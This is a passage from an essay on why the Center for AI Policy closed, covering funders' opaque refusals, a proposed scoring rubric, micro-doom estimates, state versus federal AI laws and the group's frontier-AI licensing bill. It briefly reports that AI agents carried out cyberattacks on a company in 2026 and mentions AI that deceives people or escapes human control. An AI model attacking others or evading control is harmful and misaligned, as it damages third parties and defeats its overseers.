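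Dickens had one advantage over a donor with no other information, because someone who had worked with CAIP called it one of the best organizations of its kind in Washington in the same discussion and praised it for staying nonpartisan. But Dickens admitted that he had not reassessed the field since 2024, and CAIP's reputation had fallen in the meantime.

Green-Lowe replied to the adverse-selection argument that he couldn't learn from a refusal nobody would explain. If a funder had told him whom CAIP had offended, or why its proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted that the money was better spent elsewhere. Other applicants had also received little explanation. Apart Research, an AI safety lab, complained politely about the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews. Open Philanthropy negotiated for weeks with a senior director at the Brookings Institution over a communications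 project, then turned it down without a detailed explanation. If funders are this vague with everyone, their vagueness with CAIP doesn't suggest that they were hiding something damaging.

### The proposed scoring rubric

Green-Lowe wanted funders to adopt a method he had used for five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. The organizers announced the goals, budget and timetable, explained how they would judge applications, and then scored each one against a written rubric, a list of criteria with points attached.

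A program that moved people into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. For criteria that couldn't be measured with numbers, independent judges decided whether the program met a detailed description. The organizers averaged the judges' ratings, ranked the applicants by total score and published the results. Federal law required this procedure, but Green-Lowe said that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations also thought it normal.

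He would let grantmakers overrule the total if they first wrote down why it was misleading. He thought the main benefit was that grantmakers would notice when they were favoring a project because it felt familiar, which he suspected was why they preferred research.

Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for its AI governance grants, though it applied them "holistically" and without points. Its letter to CAIP matches them only loosely:

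| Published criterion | Nearest remark in the letter |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | CAIP's strengths were "an imperfect match for its activities" |
| Track record | Lobbying record not strong enough |
| Strategic judgment | Perhaps the doubts about "political aptitudes" |
| Awareness of risks | None |
| Cost-effectiveness | Impact below the bar, with no figures |
| Scale of the budget | None |

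Green-Lowe asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought CAIP should have edited for $2 million, and how many meetings it should have held. He wrote that if he had known the donors' expectations in 2023, he might have changed CAIP's work to meet them or turned the job down.

Large funders can afford to write rubrics. Green-Lowe calculated that 5 percent of a normal overhead budget would give Open Philanthropy about $600,000 a year for the task, enough for a couple of full-time employees. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has grown since then. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 table of funders, lists 226 grants worth $400 million from it in 2025, a staff of 70 and an expected $1 billion in grants for 2026.

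Staff time is harder to find. The recruiting post for Coefficient Giving estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, so each month spent designing rubrics would delay about $2.5 million in grants. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a project to speed up grantmaking. JamesÖz had heard of open grant rounds that rejected 90 to 95 percent of applicants, and wrote that he rarely had time to explain why someone's work was a poor fit.

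That is a good excuse for sending form letters to most applicants, but a weaker one in CAIP's case, because Open Philanthropy had already spent months investigating it. Another page of explanation would have taken little time by comparison, and it would not have required a rubric.

### Would groups chase the points?

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite abuse, and that if funders rewarded meetings with Congress, for example, groups would book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staffers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it.

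Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings and keep adding criteria until the total came close to what they wanted. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. He also thought that cheating on a five-page rubric would rarely be worth the trouble for a million-dollar grant, particularly if the grantmaker could overrule the score.

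The comparison with restaurants is too favorable to him. A clean kitchen directly makes food safer, and a shelter bed is what the funder is paying for. But a meeting with a staffer is many steps away from a law, and only someone who knows Congress can tell whether the meeting was good. Scoring the quality of meetings therefore reintroduces the personal judgment that the rubric was supposed to limit. JamesÖz approvingly quoted another funder's rule that "activities are not impact", which would exclude most of the totals CAIP published.

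But he had no patience with groups that call their work too important to measure. A project that will take decades still has assumptions and milestones to check. For lobbying, Green-Lowe suggested favorable press coverage, endorsements that congressional offices quote, and the number and importance of edits to bills. These are sensible and harder to fake than meetings.

### Micro-dooms per dollar

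The Long-Term Future Fund manager who had once worked at CAIP suggested a more ambitious measure, the cost of averting one micro-doom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 100 in a million, averts 100 micro-dooms. If the project costs $1.6 million, about CAIP's annual budget, the cost is $16,000 per micro-doom. In principle, a funder could use that figure to compare a lobbying group with a research institute.

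The weakness in this calculation is the first number, the assumed reduction in risk. If the project lowers the risk by only one in a million, the cost rises to $1.6 million per micro-doom, and no available evidence could show which figure is right for CAIP. In March 2024, Green-Lowe had sent a prospective donor a 15-page estimate of the micro-dooms CAIP was averting. By 2025, the manager who had proposed the measure had concluded that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses.

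Green-Lowe thought that even a bad numerical estimate would probably be more accurate than one made without numbers. Stein-Perlman's team puts numbers on everything and finds it useful, but he wrote in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that most people's estimates are "much worse than mere intuition". He recommended that most people instead compare a new project with familiar ones of known quality.

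One major donor told Green-Lowe that it multiplied the good a group's laws would do by how close they had come to passing. He replied that CAIP should do well on this test because its bill, though less likely to pass than a modest one, would do far more good. Whether he was right depends on how unlikely the bill was to pass. If it would do 100 times as much good as a modest bill with a 5 percent chance of passing, then at a 1 percent chance its expected benefit is 20 times that of the modest bill. At a 0.01 percent chance, it is only a fifth. JamesÖz warned that people who want to change national law often assume a 1 percent chance when 0.1 or 0.01 percent would be more realistic.

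As a fallback, Green-Lowe argued that if funders could not estimate a grant's value even roughly, they should stop choosing between projects and fund every plausible one in the best category, which he believed was advocacy. Stein-Perlman agreed that choosing the right category matters more than choosing within it. But a funder who can't tell whether any particular lobbying group reduces the risk has little basis for ranking lobbying above research.

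### Whether a rubric would have changed the decision

By Green-Lowe's own measures, CAIP could have claimed three edited bills, three press releases that quoted it, and its press coverage. If the $2 million had bought only the edits, each edited bill would have cost about $670,000. Nobody can tell whether that was good value without the same figures for Americans for Responsible Innovation or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and neither the funders nor Green-Lowe published them.

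The weights would also have mattered. Suppose an evaluator gave CAIP 5 out of 5 for policy thinking and 3 for lobbying. Its average would be 4 if the two counted equally, but 3.5 if lobbying counted three times as much. Open Philanthropy had already indicated which it cared about more in a 501(c)(4), so a rubric that reflected its views would most likely have led to another refusal. To fund CAIP, Longview would have had to rank it above groups it already preferred. The best chance of a different answer was at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a rubric might have led the recommender who deferred to Washington insiders to ask them for specifics. Even there, CAIP was competing for limited 501(c)(4) money.

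It is also unclear whether funders would gain much from scoring borderline applicants more carefully. In Stein-Perlman's example, finding a $1 million project ten times as good as the funder's minimum creates 18 times as much value as deciding correctly on one that is 50 percent above or below that minimum.

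## CAIP's strategic choices and what other groups can learn from them

Events since CAIP closed partly test four of its strategic choices: lobbying Congress instead of the states, asking for a demanding law, warning about both catastrophe and everyday harms, and building a full team before it had the money to keep one. Better scoring would not have settled whether CAIP had chosen the right strategy.

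### Congress or the states

Green-Lowe chose Congress because he thought only a federal law would last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, while Congress rarely repeals its own laws. He expected state laws to be fragile too, because Congress could override (preempt) them or federal politicians could pressure a governor. His example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after members of the state's congressional delegation objected. He also thought the states were outmatched, writing that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million.

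One could reply that a modest state law is worth more than a strong federal bill that never passes. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so a law there applies to them directly. In September 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, the month CAIP stopped most of its work. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceed a certain amount of computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December. Neither law requires companies to get a permit before releasing a model, which CAIP's bill would have required.

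Green-Lowe was right to expect a federal attack on state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft bill, with sponsors from both parties, that would have overridden state laws for three years. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws.

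But by early December 2026, three and a half years after CAIP opened, Congress had passed neither a general override nor any binding safety law for the most advanced AI. The only such safety laws in the country were state laws. The Republican-led Congress had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

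The state laws may even have made a federal one more likely. AI companies want a single national rule because states have begun to write differing rules, and that gives safety advocates something to offer in negotiations. The Secure AI Project, a small group, co-sponsored SB 53 and worked with the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act. T_W, who still thought Congress should come first, recommended the group to donors and planned to give to it. Neither T_W nor Green-Lowe concluded that CAIP should have worked in the states, but the record suggests that a federal lobbying group should at least help in one or two large states, or work closely with a group that does.

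### A demanding bill

The Responsible AI Act would have applied only to developers who spend at least $1 billion training a general-purpose AI system. These developers would first need an independent auditor to confirm that their safeguards against catastrophe were adequate (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. Green-Lowe thought auditors needed the office's backing because companies that hire them voluntarily can rush them or show them only an early version of the system.

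The rest of the bill dealt with what audits might miss. If a developer, the maker of an add-on and a user together caused a catastrophe, victims could recover the full damages from any one of them, so a rich company couldn't avoid liability by blaming a partner with no money. Groups of people could sue once their losses reached $1 billion. The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. In an emergency, the government could act immediately against a system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

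In 2025, CAIP revised its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) to appeal to Republicans, who by then controlled Congress and the White House. The new version relied more on private auditors and less on federal officials. It kept the main structure of the 2024 bill, which included permits, hardware monitoring, liability rules, a dedicated office and emergency powers.

Green-Lowe did not ask for a pause in AI development because, he wrote, congressional staffers met the idea with "blank stares" and quickly ended the meeting. He guessed that a pause by the United States alone would require protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. Under his bill, the government would at least have learned who owned the chips and data centers, which it would need to know to enforce a pause later. CAIP also supported modest measures, such as more money for federal standards work, and drafted smaller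 bills on whistleblowers and cybersecurity. But other groups already specialized in the modest measures, and Green-Lowe thought CAIP could do little to speed them up.

This middle course risked producing a bill that Congress would not pass and that would still be too weak to prevent the worst outcomes. CAIP never found a powerful sponsor for it, and Green-Lowe admitted that the bill could not guarantee safety. In 2025, he thought any binding rule for American developers was at the edge of what Congress would discuss.

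A year later Congress was discussing several AI bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan were among the original backers of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. By September, according to Stan's account of a Reuters report, senators were negotiating a bill even closer to CAIP's.

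| | CAIP's bill (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Senate draft (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers spending at least $1 billion on training | Developers of the most advanced models, with duties that depend on their size | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| Safety checks | Private audit, reviewed by a federal office | Independent audits and incident reports | Still in dispute |
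| Blocking a release | The office can withhold a permit | Not among the main provisions | The government can block it, and the company can go to court |
| Legal duty | A standard of care and shared liability | Transparency and risk management | A duty to design against catastrophic risks |

There is no evidence that CAIP influenced either bill, and many other people had proposed independent audits. But the bills' resemblance to CAIP's demands shows that those demands were less eccentric than they looked in 2025. Green-Lowe's rule of asking for the strongest law that staffers would still discuss held up fairly well.

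The rule is less useful for judging what can pass. An earlier and broader House draft would have fined developers $1 million per violation and required them to undergo audits by federally licensed private organizations. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that such audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Examiner found that safety groups favored the measure, but Roll Call quoted one that thought it did too little.

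### Waiting for a crisis

Green-Lowe wanted CAIP's bill and contacts ready when a crisis created a chance to pass legislation. He pointed to the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis as precedents. He believed the movement had already wasted one such chance in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but safety advocates had neither a concrete policy nor a lobbying network.

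Something like the crisis he expected came in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to act on such "warning shots" before a real catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By then CAIP had been closed for about 15 months, and staying open that long would have cost roughly $2 million, at $133,000 a month.

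By then, though, a finished bill would have been less useful than Green-Lowe had imagined. The ten members wrote that House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Congress still lacked agreement. Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that lawmakers were finding little common ground on what to do. McDaniel (2026) found them more willing to regulate in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, but warned that regulation might take a while. Senator Ted Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The Senate negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

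CAIP's lobbyists might have helped with arguments like that one, because they knew the staffers and had spent two years on the details of audits. They would have needed money to keep working until a bill passed. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, but Dodd-Frank took almost two years from the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The current window for AI legislation may also be long, since Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

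All this makes such a group hard to fund. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year of a crisis large enough to get Congress to act. The average wait is then five years, which costs $8 million at CAIP's budget, and there is a one in three chance of no crisis in that time. A donor who reviews the group after two years will find that no crisis has happened 64 percent of the time, however good the group is.

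Green-Lowe argued for patience, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe justified the cost. He did not suggest it, but donors could also test a group's readiness by giving it a hypothetical emergency and a week to produce a bill, then asking a few former committee staffers whether they would use it. It may also be better to do the waiting inside a larger organization that has other work to show its donors in quiet years.

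### Catastrophe and everyday harms

CAIP told Congress openly that it feared a catastrophe, but it also talked about jobs, music and schools. In April 2025 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund complained to Green-Lowe that CAIP was publicly confusing unreliable AI in important systems with AI that deceives people and wipes out humanity. The manager worried that CAIP had given up a clear and honest message for political influence, or soon would.

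Green-Lowe promised that CAIP would never make that trade and pointed to three recent articles in which it had stated its fears plainly. The manager did not respond directly to the articles.

Green-Lowe raised everyday harms for practical reasons. Everyday subjects brought new staffers to CAIP's panels, and he found that discussing almost any use of AI in detail led to discussing its more dangerous uses. Job losses showed how capable the systems were becoming, and they could also bring in allies, such as the Hollywood actors who feared for their work and had supported SB 1047.

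CAIP's own pages only partly support the complaint. Its *Model Legislation* page lists job loss, privacy and bias among AI's problems, but clearly distinguishes them from the risks CAIP specializes in, which "could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse". However, CAIP had promised at its launch to tell policymakers about human extinction, and its April 2025 release on the bill mentioned only catastrophe and loss of control, which is softer wording but hardly evasive.

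Congress has since become more willing to hear about catastrophic risks from AI. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that two long congressional reports on AI had mentioned existential risk only in footnotes that dismissed it. By June 2026, catastrophic risk was one of the few subjects on which AI legislation was gaining support, according to *A view from DC* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ControlAI, which campaigns openly on the risk of extinction, also had no trouble getting meetings with lawmakers.

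Lawmakers may still find some catastrophes more plausible than others. Cruz said his talks with other senators were about biological and nuclear threats, which Congress understood long before AI. An AI system escaping human control is a stranger idea, although the attacks by OpenAI's agents have probably made it less so.

T_W concluded that at least one lobbying group should speak frankly about catastrophic risk instead of choosing more comfortable language. The manager's complaint suggests that groups should also say which danger a proposal would reduce whenever they present one. An event about music can introduce a staffer to CAIP, but the staffer should not leave thinking that a bill on catastrophic risk will protect songwriters.

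### A full team on short money

Green-Lowe had rejected a smaller team because his two lobbyists needed support from experts and organizers. He could have dropped a part-time junior researcher, but that would have saved little, and he expected a good fundraiser to bring in more money than the position cost.

CAIP's history is the best argument against him, because CAIP held most of its meetings and got all three of its accepted edits before it had ten staff. The edited bills belonged to the Congress that ended in January 2025. Six people at $160,000 a year each would have cost $80,000 a month instead of $133,000. The money that paid ten people for three months would therefore have paid six for five months, which would have delayed the closure but not prevented it.

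A reserve would have helped more. Six months of spending at $133,000 a month comes to about $800,000, and CAIP had $150,000 at the beginning of May 2025. With the full reserve, it could have stayed open until about the end of October. It would have heard from the Future of Life Institute in June and might have received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September or October. Without one of those grants, it would still have closed before Anthropic's first large gift to AI advocacy in February 2026.

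The best time for CAIP to build a reserve was 2024, when Green-Lowe needed about one hour to raise a year's salary for a new employee. The reserve equals five such salaries, which would have taken about five hours to raise at that rate. Raising it would surely have been harder than that, because donors prefer paying for new staff to funding a reserve. Each new hire added $80,000 to the reserve CAIP needed, so a group could decide not to hire until it has raised both the salary and the extra reserve. Neither Green-Lowe nor T_W proposed such a rule.

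CAIP's donors also belonged to one fairly small circle, which made them more like a single source of money than several. A group might have four donors who each provide a quarter of its income and each have a 20 percent chance of stopping in a given year. The group then has about a 3 percent chance of losing more than half its income if the donors decide independently, but a 20 percent chance if they all follow the same advice. CAIP's risk was probably closer to the higher figure. A group in that position needs a larger reserve than usual, or some donors from outside effective altruism.

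CAIP could also have set up its companion charity earlier. Forty percent of its work, or $640,000 a year, qualified for charitable money. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute each pair a charity with a separate lobbying arm. A new group could do the same from the start, or ask an existing charity to accept tax-deductible gifts on its behalf while it waits for approval.

One lesson Green-Lowe drew is that funders should say what results they expect before a group hires. An advocacy group can also raise this itself by writing its own targets, asking its main donors whether meeting those targets would be enough to renew a grant, and waiting for their answer before hiring.

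### A successor and a training program

T_W wanted someone to start a "CAIP 2.0", a 501(c)(4) that would promote ambitious legislation and speak frankly about catastrophic risk. Several people had told T_W the idea excited them, and T_W had compiled CAIP's internal documents for anyone willing to try.

Other groups now do parts of CAIP's job. ControlAI is at least as frank about extinction, but it wants to prohibit superintelligence rather than license advanced AI through audits. The AI Policy Network, which began lobbying Congress in early 2024, also warns about AI escaping human control. Public First Action has far more money than CAIP did. None of them has publicly adopted the Responsible AI Act, and there is no clear sign of a new group that combines a complete bill, regular lobbying and CAIP's bluntness. The case for starting one is weaker than it was in September 2025, because members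 of Congress are now writing provisions like the Act's into their own bills.

T_W also proposed an organization to train advocates. More than ten fellowships prepared people for research on AI safety, but none led directly into advocacy, where most people had at least ten years of experience. T_W suggested copying Talos, which prepares people for policy careers in Europe, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider applications.

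There is no clear sign that anyone has started such a program. It would probably be more useful now than when T_W proposed it, because funding for advocacy has grown much faster than the number of people with ten years of experience can.
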